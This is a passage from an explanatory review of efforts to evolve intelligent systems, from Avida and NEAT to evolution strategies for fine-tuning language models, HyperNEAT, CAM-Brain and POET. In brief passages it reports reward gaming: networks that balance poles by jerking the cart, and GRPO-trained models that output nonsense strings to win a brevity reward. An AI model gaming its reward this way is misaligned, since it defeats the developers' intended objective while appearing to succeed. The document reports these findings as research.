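Sharma still used some guidance. One rule adjusted the environment's harshness to keep 70% to 90% of the population viable, and another reintroduced old genomes when novelty fell too low. Without either rule, more than 90% of runs failed.

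In a further experiment, organisms could change their surroundings by releasing a long-lasting chemical. In a control group, releasing it used the same energy but had no effect. After 50,000 generations, behaviour was equally simple in both groups, with a phenotype complexity of zero. This was far below the earlier plateau, so the result provides little evidence about what would break that plateau. Sharma suspects that a world with fixed physical laws may be unable to support open-ended evolution, and plans to let the laws evolve too.

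In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) studied a model in which organisms have no maximum size. An organism is any connected group of occupied cells on a square grid. A hash function, which turns any input into an effectively random number, gives each organism's pattern a fixed score. The computer repeatedly picks two occupied cells, compares the patterns they belong to, and copies the higher-scoring pattern over the other, with some errors. There may always be a larger pattern that scores higher than any current one.

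On a grid 200 cells wide, patterns averaged only about three cells, yet the number of distinct patterns kept rising throughout runs of 20,000 steps. This novelty is trivial, because with the model's standard 1,000 cell types, a row of three cells can take a billion forms.

On grids at least 320 cells wide, more than half of the runs instead produced patterns of tens of thousands of cells. Horiguchi and Sayama traced this growth to how the model picks cells for contests. Because it picks them at random, larger patterns enter more contests and get more chances to copy themselves. On smaller grids, the edges stopped this growth. When the researchers joined opposite edges, runaway growth occurred in 29 of 30 runs, including on grids 200 cells wide. As patterns grew, their average score tended to fall, so measuring complexity by size alone would have wrongly suggested progress.

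Novelty may run out because a program exhausts the available rewards, as in Avida, or gets stuck at a design that no small change improves, as in Tierra. Earlier researchers proposed that open-ended evolution requires a large space of possible forms, ecological interactions and hierarchical organisation, according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025). Tierra had an enormous space of possible programs and a lively ecology, so those two conditions are not enough.

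### Why programmers don't evolve software

If evolution could readily build complex programs, programmers would presumably use it. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) reviewed the field and found that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He calls software non-trivial if an average programmer would need at least an hour to write it.

His most striking example is AI Programmer, a system whose creators said it could generate complete programs. It needed 5,700 generations to write a program that printed "hi" followed by random characters, and about six million to write one that printed "I love all humans". He also argues that researchers don't leave long runs going indefinitely, as they would if the runs kept producing interesting results.

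Yampolskiy's explanation, in the conclusion of *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, is that the space of working programs is enormous and discrete, so small changes seldom lead from one working program to a better one. A fitness function for complex software may also be as hard to write as the software itself. He doubts that overly simple environments are the cause, because the internet is complex and already contains self-modifying viruses. This argument is less convincing, since a complex environment helps only if it affects which variants survive, and most random changes to ordinary code break it in any environment.

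A participant in an online discussion of *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* replied that Avida does produce complexity when its fitness functions resemble those in nature. EQU may pass the one-hour test, since a programmer new to Avida's language could well need an hour to write it. But the shortest version Lenski and colleagues wrote by hand has 19 instructions, and Yampolskiy meant software that could replace full-time programmers. By that standard, his conclusion still holds for evolution alone. The 2024 replicators are no longer than EQU, and neither Genesis nor Hash Chemistry produced useful software. Evolution guided by language models has done much better, but those models were trained on code that people wrote, so this approach doesn't start from scratch.

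### From logic functions to minds

Avida gives a rough idea of how far evolved programs are from minds. In the populations that evolved EQU, the function typically depended on 28 instructions. Each was one of 26 possible instructions, which takes 4.7 bits to specify, so specifying all 28 exactly would take about 130 bits. Each population went through 12 million genomes on average, or more than 90,000 per bit, whereas the theoretical best is one or two bits per genome evaluated. Fewer than half of the populations evolved EQU.

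At Avida's rate, evolving the $10^8$ bits that Kimura estimated for higher animals would take about nine trillion evaluations. This is a crude extrapolation because Avida's populations also evolved other functions, many different programs can perform EQU, and nobody knows how many bits a mind requires. The rate might also change in a much larger search, since Avida's results show that success depends heavily on the available stepping stones.

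The failure of small worlds to produce minds is also weak evidence that larger ones would fail. Hash Chemistry behaved very differently once its grid was slightly wider, although the change increased size but not ability. More importantly, these worlds hardly reward intelligence. Each of Avida's logic problems has the same rule in every generation, so a program that inherits the rule gains nothing from learning. To test whether evolution can produce minds, an experiment would need organisms that can learn and a world that changes too quickly for inherited answers to be enough.

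## Experiments that evolve neural networks directly

Neural networks suit evolution better than machine code does. Slightly changing the strength of one connection (its weight) usually changes a network's behaviour only slightly, so small improvements are easier to find. Networks can also learn, which would have given Avida's programs no advantage. Researchers have evolved networks' weights, their wiring and the procedures they use to learn.

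Gradient descent is the standard that evolutionary methods have to beat. It uses backpropagation, which works backwards through a network to calculate the gradient, meaning how the score would change with each weight. This takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. With the computation of about three forward runs, gradient descent can therefore determine how to adjust every weight in a network with a billion of them, whereas an evolutionary method gets one score per run. But if the score is the outcome of a game, backpropagation can't calculate a usable gradient, and developers usually turn to reinforcement learning, which tries varied actions and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Its estimates of the gradient are noisy, so evolution has a better chance of competing with it.

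### Evolving the wiring

*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT, a method that evolves a network's wiring along with its weights. The genome is a list of connections. A mutation can adjust the weights, connect two units, or insert a new unit into an existing connection. When a unit is inserted, the connection into it gets a weight of 1 and the connection out of it keeps the old weight, so the network's behaviour barely changes at first.

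Crossover is harder with networks than with strings of bits. Two networks may contain the same three units in different orders, A-B-C and C-B-A, and compute the same function. Crossing them can produce C-B-C, which has lost A. NEAT avoids this by giving every new connection a serial number, which its descendants inherit, so that crossover can line up genes with a common origin. It also groups similar networks into species, and each network competes mainly within its own species. This protects new units, which tend to lower a network's score until their weights have adjusted and would otherwise seldom survive that long.

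The main test was to keep two hinged poles upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. When the networks received the speeds of the cart and poles as well as their positions, NEAT needed 3,600 evaluations on average with a population of 150, while an older method that evolved only the weights needed 80,000. In a harder version without the speeds, NEAT used a population of 1,000 and needed 33,184 evaluations, about a fifth as many as the best method with fixed wiring. The harder version required a special fitness function because networks could otherwise keep the poles up by jerking the cart back and forth, without computing the speeds.

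NEAT starts with no units between input and output and adds them only as they prove useful. When Stanley and Miikkulainen gave every network ten such units from the start and turned off growth, 80% of runs failed. Starting small kept the number of weights low, and the successful networks in the easier test had at most four of these units. This method is a good way to search a small space, but these results are little evidence of how it would perform on networks with millions of weights.

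### Evolving millions of weights

At OpenAI, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, fixed the wiring and evolved only the weights, starting from random values. In each round, their evolution strategy makes $n$ copies of the network and adds a different random perturbation $\epsilon_i$, scaled by $\sigma$, to the weights of each. It scores every copy and then updates the original weights $\theta$:

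$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $F_i$ is the score of copy $i$ and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The update is the average of the perturbations, weighted by their scores and divided by the noise scale. All the copies are discarded after the round, but the update moves the next generation towards those that scored well.

In an example network with only two weights, raising the first by one unit adds 3 to the score and raising the second by one unit subtracts 1, so the gradient is $(3, -1)$. With $\sigma = 1$ and scores measured relative to the unperturbed network, the perturbation $(1, 0.5)$ raises the score by 2.5 and contributes $2.5 \times (1, 0.5) = (2.5, 1.25)$, which on its own would move the second weight the wrong way. The perturbation $(-0.5, 1)$ lowers the score by 2.5 and contributes $(1.25, -2.5)$. The average contribution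 is $(1.875, -0.625)$, which points exactly along the gradient.

Salimans and colleagues used evolution to teach a simulated humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores, and in ten minutes on 1,440 cores. The total computation was similar, at roughly 200 and 240 core-hours, because evolution spreads over many machines unusually well. If the machines share the random seeds for the perturbations, they only need to exchange scores.

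They also trained networks to play 51 Atari video games from the images on the screen. Training for each game took about an hour on 720 cores. The evolved networks beat those trained by A3C, a leading reinforcement-learning method of the time, on 23 games and lost on 28. Evolution generally needed three to ten times as much play, but it needed no backpropagation, so the total computation was about the same. The evolved network scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things right before earning any points, and the method makes no change to the network when every copy scores zero.

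Evolution strategies are closer to gradient descent than their name suggests, because each update estimates the gradient. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues at Uber, 2017) therefore tested a simple genetic algorithm that does not estimate the gradient. Each generation had about 1,000 networks with over four million weights each. The best became parents, and each offspring was a copy of one parent with random noise added to its weights.

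Of 13 Atari games, the genetic algorithm had the best score on three, evolution strategies on three, DQN (another reinforcement-learning method) on three, and A3C on four. The genetic algorithm trained in about four hours on one powerful desktop computer, compared with seven to ten days for DQN, although DQN trained on only a fifth as much play. On the walking task, however, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as evolution strategies and did slightly worse.

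Such and colleagues also tested random search, which generates random networks and keeps the best without evolving them. It beat A3C on six of the 13 games and DQN on three. In Frostbite, the player must jump between moving ice floes to build an igloo and then enter it. In under an hour, random search found a network that did this and scored 3,620 points, while DQN averaged 797. Evolution still beat random search on every game, so selection helped. But because random search can sometimes do well on these games, success at them is weak evidence that evolution could produce a mind.

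Another experiment used a maze in which heading straight for the goal leads into a dead end. The genetic algorithm got stuck there when it rewarded networks for getting close to the goal, but found the way out when it rewarded them only for ending up in new places. Evolution strategies, DQN and a close relative of A3C all failed, but none of them had a comparable incentive to explore.

### The arithmetic of random directions

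In the two-weight example, one perturbation captured half of the gradient's squared length, and two captured all of it. In general, $n$ random perturbations of $d$ weights capture about $n/d$. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of the gradient is the sum of its squared components along any $d$ perpendicular directions. A random direction favours none of them, so on average it captures $1/d$ of the total. When $d$ is large, random directions are almost perpendicular to one another, so the shares of $n$ of them simply add up. With 30 perturbations and a billion weights, the share is

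$$\frac{n}{d} = \frac{30}{10^{9}} = 3 \times 10^{-8}$$

The resulting update makes an angle of about 89.99 degrees with the gradient, so it is nearly all noise. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) proves a matching result for scores that change linearly with the weights. The expected squared error of the estimate is about $d/n$ times the squared length of the gradient, which is a factor of 33 million in this case. If every weight mattered equally, about 33 million such updates, using a billion perturbations in total, would make as much progress as one step of gradient descent.

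But weights don't all matter equally. Salimans and colleagues describe a model that receives each of its inputs twice. It has twice as many weights, but the problem is no harder, because half of the changes make no difference. Noise in directions that don't affect the score is harmless. If only 1,000 directions mattered, 30 perturbations would capture 3% of the useful gradient, and about 33 updates would make as much progress as one gradient step. In practice, Salimans and colleagues found that larger networks did slightly better than smaller ones.

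### Thirty candidates, billions of weights

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied almost the same update to language models with up to eight billion weights, using a population of only 30. The models had already been trained by gradient descent, and the aim was to fine-tune them, or improve them at a particular task.

The main task was Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target number by doing basic arithmetic on given numbers. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as $100 \times (6 + 3) + 50$. The baselines were two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All methods had the same number of training evaluations.

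| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |
| Average of all seven models tested | 7.7% | 25.6% | 29.1% | 44.1% |

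In most cases, evolution needed less than a fifth of the evaluations to match reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for every evolutionary run on Countdown, but tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model.

In a second task, they rewarded a model for giving short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to output short strings of nonsense symbols, unless a penalty kept them close to the original model. Models trained with evolution didn't do this, even without the penalty. This is encouraging, but evolution can still find unintended ways to earn reward, as the networks that jerked the cart show.

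Qiu and colleagues suggest several reasons for the results. Reinforcement learning adds randomness at every word or part of a word, so a long answer accumulates a lot of noise, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which choices helped. Evolution adds randomness once, to the weights, then lets the model answer without adding more. Averaging over many perturbed models also smooths out a score that changes abruptly with the weights. Language models may also have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that relatively few directions of change in the weights matter for a given task. The researchers say their account still needs direct evidence.

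Only the last explanation addresses the $n/d$ arithmetic, and the experiments' settings lend it some support. In one set of brevity runs, noise alone would have moved each weight by about 0.003 over 1,000 rounds, three times the size of a single perturbation. The model still gave sensible answers after billions of such random shifts, so most directions can't have mattered much.

Evolution could have added at most 120 kilobytes of information to the model. Once the random seeds are fixed, the final weights depend only on the starting model and the scores, and there were a thousand rounds of 30 scores at 32 bits each. The model's seven billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 14 gigabytes, so the scores could have supplied only a tiny part of what it knew. They could still change how the model used abilities it already had. Reinforcement learning from one reward per answer has a similar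 limitation, which is one reason developers apply it to models that have already learned from text.

### Making each candidate cheaper

A population of 30 is small partly because every candidate needs its own version of billions of weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) describes EGGROLL, a method that needs far fewer random numbers to create each version. Most of a network's weights are stored in large tables called matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries, and an ordinary perturbation needs a random number for each. EGGROLL draws one random number for each row and one for each column, 8,192 in all, and computes the perturbation to each entry by multiplying its row's number by its column's number. The resulting table of perturbations is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of low-rank matrix.

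The main saving is in running the candidates, because the processor can apply the shared weights to a whole batch at once and then add a small correction for each candidate. Large populations run at up to 91% of the speed of using the model without training it. For models with a billion weights, this makes training about a hundred times faster than with ordinary evolution strategies.

Although each perturbation is restricted, the sum of many of them can be any matrix, so the restriction doesn't rule out good directions. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that, for a matrix of this size, rank-one perturbations increase the sampling error by only 0.098%. They also construct an artificial problem in which the method moves away from the best solution, although this can't happen when the score is a quadratic function of the weights. EGGROLL needs far less computing power for each random direction, but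 it still needs as many directions.

Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned RWKV-7 models, which use little memory per answer and so leave room for large populations. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, given the same hardware and time, EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown and GRPO reached 23%. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once on each chip, compared with 64 for GRPO. In 12 hours on 32 chips, EGGROLL also raised the score of a model with 14 billion weights from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME. GRPO needed too much memory to run at that size. On Qwen models, which have the more common transformer design, the two methods performed about equally, so some of EGGROLL's advantage depends on choosing a model that suits it.

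### Replications and a dispute about forgetting

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) objects that Qiu and colleagues relied mostly on one dataset and did not thoroughly examine how models deteriorate as training continues. It extends the comparison to several datasets and reports that models lose abilities they had before. A possible reason is that an update that is mostly noise changes a great many weights, and changes that are irrelevant to Countdown may matter for other tasks.

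*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) disputes this explanation. It finds that, under appropriate training settings, models largely kept their other abilities even when their weights had changed a lot. It attributes the earlier losses to overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training examples. Both findings can be true if forgetting depends on the settings, in which case anyone using evolution has to check for it.

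The large lead of evolution strategies over reinforcement learning in the original results now looks specific to certain tasks and models. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) finds that evolution strategies and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reach similar accuracy but change the weights in different ways. According to *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, GRPO does better when a model gets one attempt, and evolution does better when it gets several and only one has to be right. The paper therefore combines the two methods in sequence.

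There is much stronger evidence that evolution strategies can fine-tune large models at all. Kaya and Hashemi improved EGGROLL by scoring each perturbation once and comparing it with the rest of the population, instead of scoring it in both directions. For the same running time, their version did significantly better in 11 of 14 fine-tuning settings and significantly worse in none, with models of up to 14 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the gains were between 2.9 and 14.1 percentage points.

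Evolution can also use scores that are hard to optimize with backpropagation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) compares a model's answer to a question with its separate answer about whether it knows, and rewards the model when the two are consistent. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies EGGROLL to networks whose units communicate in all-or-nothing pulses, which give backpropagation no slope to follow.

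### Starting from random weights

Fine-tuning experiments show that evolution can improve a mind-like system that gradient descent has already built, but they can't show that evolution is an independent route to AGI, because that requires starting without a trained model. The Atari and walking experiments started from random weights, but on narrow tasks. Sarkar and colleagues went further and evolved a small language model from scratch.

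The model had six layers, each 256 units wide, and learned to predict text one character at a time. Its weights were 8-bit whole numbers, which are hard to train by gradient descent. Evolution with a population of 1,048,576 brought its error down to 3.40 bits per byte of text (lower is better). A transformer of the same depth and width, trained by gradient descent on equally small batches of text, reached 3.58. Evolution did much worse with a population of two.

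This is a success for evolution from scratch, but the comparison makes evolution look stronger than it is. The two networks had different designs, the small batches limited how much text gradient descent could use, and the transformer's training used a plain version of gradient descent that developers rarely use for transformers. Evolution also took about 180 times as many hours of computing.

The population was large because the network started with random weights and had everything to learn. One 256-by-256 matrix has 65,536 weights, and a network of this size probably has a few million in all. A million perturbations could therefore capture a substantial share of the gradient, whereas 30 would have captured almost none of it. Thirty were enough for Qiu and colleagues because their model had already learned most of what it needed, and few directions in weight space still mattered.

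If evolution always took 180 times as much computation as gradient descent, training GPT-6 Astra with it would take about $1.7 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, or about three and a half years on the largest known data centre. The real ratio would probably be much larger, because the population has to grow with the number of directions in parameter space that affect performance. The model would also still be learning from text that people wrote, so evolution would not be producing intelligence on its own.

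### Evolving the learning algorithm

Evolution can search for a procedure that learns a network's weights, instead of evolving the weights themselves. This search is an outer loop, and the learning each candidate does in its lifetime is an inner loop. Real, Liang and colleagues at Google (2020) tried this in *AutoML-Zero*, starting from empty programs.

Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers. A mutation could add or remove an instruction, change what an instruction worked on, or rewrite a whole part at random. The programs could use 65 operations from school-level mathematics, such as multiplying a vector by a number. Real and colleagues deliberately left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning. They scored each program on several tasks with different correct answers, so a program could not score well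 just by inheriting the answers to one task.

The experiments typically used between 100 and 1,000 processor cores, each with its own population of 100 to 1,000 programs, and the populations regularly exchanged members. Each core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, so an experiment could test roughly 90 billion to 4 trillion programs in five days. The experiments needed this many tests because good programs can be as rare as one in a trillion, even for a trivial task. They could run so many only because each test was tiny. The image tasks, for example, reduced each picture from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256.

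Evolution built two-layer neural networks that learned by backpropagation on tasks whose answers came from randomly generated networks. On tasks that involved sorting small images into two classes, it found programs that outperformed a hand-designed network of the same kind. These programs used known techniques, such as averaging weights over the course of training. When data were scarce, evolution found a technique similar to dropout, which randomly disrupts a network during training to stop it from memorising its examples.

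The experiment still depended on people to decide that a program should learn from labelled examples, divide it into three parts and supply the vector and matrix operations that neural networks need. The evolved programs were also decades behind the research of 2020. But evolution found gradient descent without being given it. A search for a good learner can therefore avoid the worst of the $n/d$ arithmetic, because the outer loop only has to find a short program, while the inner loop computes the full gradient and adjusts the weights.

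## Attempts to evolve brain-scale systems through growth and learning

Animal genomes contain rules for growing a network as well as rules for learning. For a large brain, there is no alternative.

### The genomic bottleneck

The neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compared the size of the human genome with the size of a complete wiring list for the brain. The genome has about $3 \times 10^9$ letters of four kinds. Each letter carries two bits, so the genome can hold at most $6 \times 10^9$ bits, which is under a gigabyte. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons and at least $10^{14}$ connections. Picking out one neuron from $10^{11}$ takes about 37 bits, so a list of where every connection goes would need

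$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

This list is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even without the strengths of the connections. If Kimura was right that selection has accumulated only $10^8$ bits since the Cambrian, the list is 37 million times that amount. A nematode's genome could hold such a list, because the 7,000 or so connections between its 302 neurons would take only about seven kilobytes.

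Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The human genome can't contain a full description of a finished brain, so it must encode rules for building one. These rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size, and the neocortex, the outer layer of mammals' brains, may consist largely of one small circuit repeated many times. Any other information in an adult brain must come from experience or chance.

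Zador thinks the inherited rules explain more of animal behaviour than learning does. Spiders can hunt from birth, and colts can walk within hours. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows typical of their own species. An animal that is 98% competent at birth will outcompete one that needs a month of practice to reach the same level. Learning is worth the delay when the world changes within a lifetime. For example, an animal that eats fruit can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit is. However, people spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal, so spiders and colts may be a poor guide to general intelligence.

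The bottleneck is mostly good news for artificial evolution, because the search is for something under a gigabyte in size. Our genome could have been bigger, since some lungfish have genomes more than 40 times as large, but its small size may even help. Zador suggests that a tight limit favours general-purpose rules. For example, the brain areas that handle sight and hearing have similar wiring. But a short set of rules can still be very hard to find, as Valiant's parity functions show.

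Zador also concluded that a machine able to do what people do would have to follow the brain's design principles. The language models of 2026 are evidence against this, because they match experts at much intellectual work without brain-like wiring.

### HyperNEAT

Indirect encoding applies the same idea to artificial networks: a short genome gives rules for growing a large structure instead of listing its parts. Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci (2009), in *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known version, HyperNEAT. It uses NEAT to evolve a small network whose only job is to set the weights of a big one:

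1. The experimenter places the units of the big network at fixed points on a plane, so that each unit has coordinates.
2. NEAT supplies a small network, called a CPPN, which takes in four numbers and gives out one.
3. For every pair of units, the computer feeds the coordinates of both into the CPPN and uses the output as the weight of the connection between them: $w = \text{CPPN}(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)$.
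4. The big network attempts the task, and its score becomes the fitness of the CPPN.
5. NEAT copies and mutates the best CPPNs, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose there are three inputs at positions −1, 0 and 1 along one row, three outputs at the same positions along another, and a CPPN that computes $1 - |x_1 - x_2|$. The weights are then:

| | Output at −1 | Output at 0 | Output at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
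| Input at −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Input at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Input at 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Each input excites the output opposite it, and the inputs at the ends inhibit the output furthest away. With 1,000 units in each row, the same formula sets a million weights. If a mutation changes the 1 in the formula to 0.5, all million weights fall by 0.5, and every input excites a narrower band of outputs. A genome that listed the weights separately would need a million coordinated mutations to make the same change.

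Stanley and colleagues used HyperNEAT to evolve networks with over eight million connections that could tell visual patterns apart. This is a large advance on earlier networks that balanced poles with a handful of units, though the brain has about 12 million times as many connections. HyperNEAT works well when a task suits regular wiring. It is much less useful for storing thousands of unrelated facts, because no short formula describes them. Basic HyperNEAT also keeps a network's weights fixed throughout its lifetime, so the network can't learn those facts by changing its weights.

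Building a network from a short genome can also take a lot of computation. A later version, ES-HyperNEAT, uses the CPPN to determine where the units go. It divides the plane into quarters and keeps dividing any region where the CPPN's output varies a lot. Five rounds of division can produce 1,024 squares, and ten can produce over a million. According to *On Scaling Coordinate-Based Neuroevolution* (2026), the computation becomes prohibitive beyond five rounds.

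### CAM-Brain

Hugo de Garis tried to reach brain scale by evolving thousands of small circuits and joining them together. He had earlier evolved networks to control a simulated four-legged creature called Lizzy, with one network for each behaviour, such as turning left or pecking at food. In *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (de Garis, 1996), he recalled that virtually every network he tried to evolve succeeded. But each new network slowed the simulation, which in practice limited him to about a dozen. He therefore began a project at the ATR laboratories in Japan in 1993 to evolve circuits in hardware, aiming to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001.

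The circuits grew inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each update their state using a fixed rule and their neighbours' states. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) describes the final design. Each circuit, or module, was a cube of 13,824 cells with room for 1,152 neurons. The genome gave every cell six bits of growth instructions, such as "turn left" or "split in three", which guided fibres as they spread from the neurons. The machine then sent signals through the circuit and scored it by how closely the output matched a target.

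Evolving one module could take 60,000 evaluations, or 829 billion cell updates, which took an earlier machine 69 minutes. The CAM-Brain Machine, built from 72 reprogrammable chips, could make up to 152 billion updates a second, so the same run would take at least about five and a half seconds. De Garis and colleagues gave the time per module as about a second, which is right for a smaller run.

The human work was far slower than the evolution. In *An artificial brain*, De Garis and Korkin (2001) planned a brain of 64,000 modules and 75 million neurons to control a robot kitten. Engineers had to choose each module's function and write its fitness measure, which was expected to take half an hour on average. Other people would decide how the modules connected. At a second per module, the machine would evolve all the modules in 18 hours, while the engineers would need 32,000 hours, so faster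 evolution would hardly have shortened the project.

Nobody found out whether the brain would work. De Garis moved in 2000 to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which bought one of the four machines for half a million dollars. In an account that Broderick (2002) reposted in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, he says that the machine repeatedly cut off the building's power and that Starlab's chief executive did not pay the full price. He says the hardware designer, who had access to the machine over the internet, switched it off. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001, and de Garis had seen the machine running for only about a month. His account is one side of a bitter dispute, but even he does not claim that anyone had assembled a brain.

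The project ended for financial reasons, but the published results give little reason to think the kitten would have become very intelligent. In simulations, single modules evolved to detect patterns or produce a wave. One module followed an arbitrary target curve fairly well, but only for a limited time. De Garis and Korkin proposed producing longer behaviours by using a separate module for each slice of time. This might reproduce a movement specified in advance, but it wouldn't help the robot deal with new situations.

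CAM-Brain also lacked a bottleneck. Each module's genome had 91,008 bits, or 79 per neuron, whereas the human genome has at most 0.06 per neuron. Each module had its own genome, so a useful growth rule that evolved in one did not spread to the others.

De Garis expected evolved brains to be too complex to understand, and considered this a strength of the method. He used the term "complexity independence" to mean that a system's internal complexity doesn't matter as long as its fitness score keeps rising, so engineers can build things they could never design. He conceded that this might not be good science, because the products "tend to be black boxes". In a February 2000 email headed *Re: (fwd)Hugo de Garis*, he wrote, "I have no idea how my evolved circuits do their thing", adding that each circuit was too complex and that there would be too many of them.

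The argument's weak point is its condition that the score keeps rising. Complexity does matter if it makes improvements harder to find, as it does when the value of each part depends on many others. Also, only the insides of the modules were opaque to de Garis. People were to choose what each module did and how it connected to the others, so they would fully steer selection without understanding the circuits.

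### Clune's three pillars

CAM-Brain's engineers had to design the overall layout and write every task, and its modules did not learn once they were in place. Clune proposed automating all of this with an AI-generating algorithm, a process that would start simple and produce general intelligence by itself. The algorithm would have three pillars.

One pillar is searching for network architectures. By 2019, networks found this way had outperformed hand-designed ones on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

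Another approach is to search for ways of learning. Some methods look for starting weights from which gradient descent can learn a new task quickly. Others train a network and then fix its weights, so that it learns through changes in its activity, much as a person keeps a phone number in mind. Clune's group also built networks in which some units turn learning on or off elsewhere in the network, which helps it keep old skills. One of these networks learned 600 tasks in sequence.

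Clune considers the last pillar, generating the environments in which agents learn, the least understood and probably the hardest. An agent can become very good at Go by playing against itself, but that won't teach it to drive or write poetry. Rewarding general intelligence directly wouldn't work, even if someone could measure it. In an example Clune borrows from Stanley and Lehman, anyone who tried to breed intelligence from bacteria by giving them IQ tests would have nothing to select. Scores can also be misleading. The microwave oven came out of radar research, and a programme that rewarded engineers for heating food slightly faster would probably have missed it.

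He therefore favours a process that keeps generating new challenges without a final goal, and expects general intelligence to emerge eventually as the solution to some of them. The only evidence for this is life on Earth, which evolved in a far richer environment than any simulation.

Clune's proposal is broader than artificial evolution, because gradient-based methods can also run the outer loop. He thought this approach was more likely than hand-building to produce general AI first, though he was very uncertain. The leading models since then have mostly followed neither plan. People designed their architectures and learning algorithms, and the models learned from human writing instead of generated environments.

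### POET

The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), which Clune developed with Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, was an early test of the environment pillar. Each environment is an obstacle course for a simulated walking robot. A few numbers set how hilly the ground is, how wide the gaps are and how tall the tree stumps are. POET starts with one easy course and one network to control the robot, then repeats these steps:

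1. It trains each network on its own course.
2. When a network does well enough, POET copies its course and changes the copy slightly.
3. It tests existing networks on the new course, and discards the course if it is too hard for all of them or too easy for any of them.
4. It gives the new course a copy of the network that did best there, and continues training the old pairs as well.
5. From time to time, it tries networks on one another's courses and replaces any that a newcomer beats.

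The exchanges were important because a network often got stuck with a mediocre way of walking until one from a different course replaced it and went on to do much better. In the original 2019 experiments, POET solved courses that networks failed to solve when trained on them directly or on a series of steadily harder versions. The useful preparation for a course was therefore sometimes a different kind of course, which a designer would have been unlikely to choose. This is good evidence for evolving tasks and solvers together, and it partly addresses the problem that nobody knows the right stages in advance.

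But POET could only generate obstacle courses. The few numbers that specify each course can't describe a door, a lake or a game of chess, so its robots could never need to do more than walk better. Clune proposes letting a neural network generate the environments, since a suitable network could in principle produce any environment. In an early experiment, his group trained such a network to produce teaching material for a second network. The second network learned to recognise handwritten digits four times as fast from this material as from real examples, although a person wouldn't recognise the material as digits. That experiment had a fixed goal, however, and allowing any environment makes the search space vastly larger, which Clune acknowledges could make the search intractable.

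Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in a 2024 position paper that open-endedness is essential for superhuman AI. They call a system open-ended for an observer if its output keeps surprising that observer but becomes more predictable as the observer studies more of it. Random noise doesn't qualify, because studying it doesn't make it more predictable. POET would eventually stop qualifying, once an observer had seen enough of its obstacle courses, much as other digital worlds level off. The definition also bears on control, because a system whose output became too strange for people to learn from would no longer count as open-ended for human observers, however inventive it was. De Garis's black boxes might have failed to qualify for this reason.

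### Learning algorithms evolved in 2026

Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, evolved the rule a network uses to learn from reward. They kept the network's design fixed and barred several standard techniques to encourage new ones. Random changes to a training program usually break it, so a language model proposed the mutations and crossovers. To evaluate each candidate, they used it to train networks from scratch, five times on each of five tasks.

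Sygkounas and colleagues then tested the best two rules on ten tasks against four standard algorithms. The better evolved rule for each task outperformed the best standard algorithm on three tasks, tied on two and did worse on five. It scored 248 against the algorithm's 95 in a simulated swimming task, but 1,604 against 4,595 in a walking task. These results use the highest score from each training run, and performance often declined afterwards. They describe the rules as new combinations of known mechanisms, not fundamentally new ways of learning.

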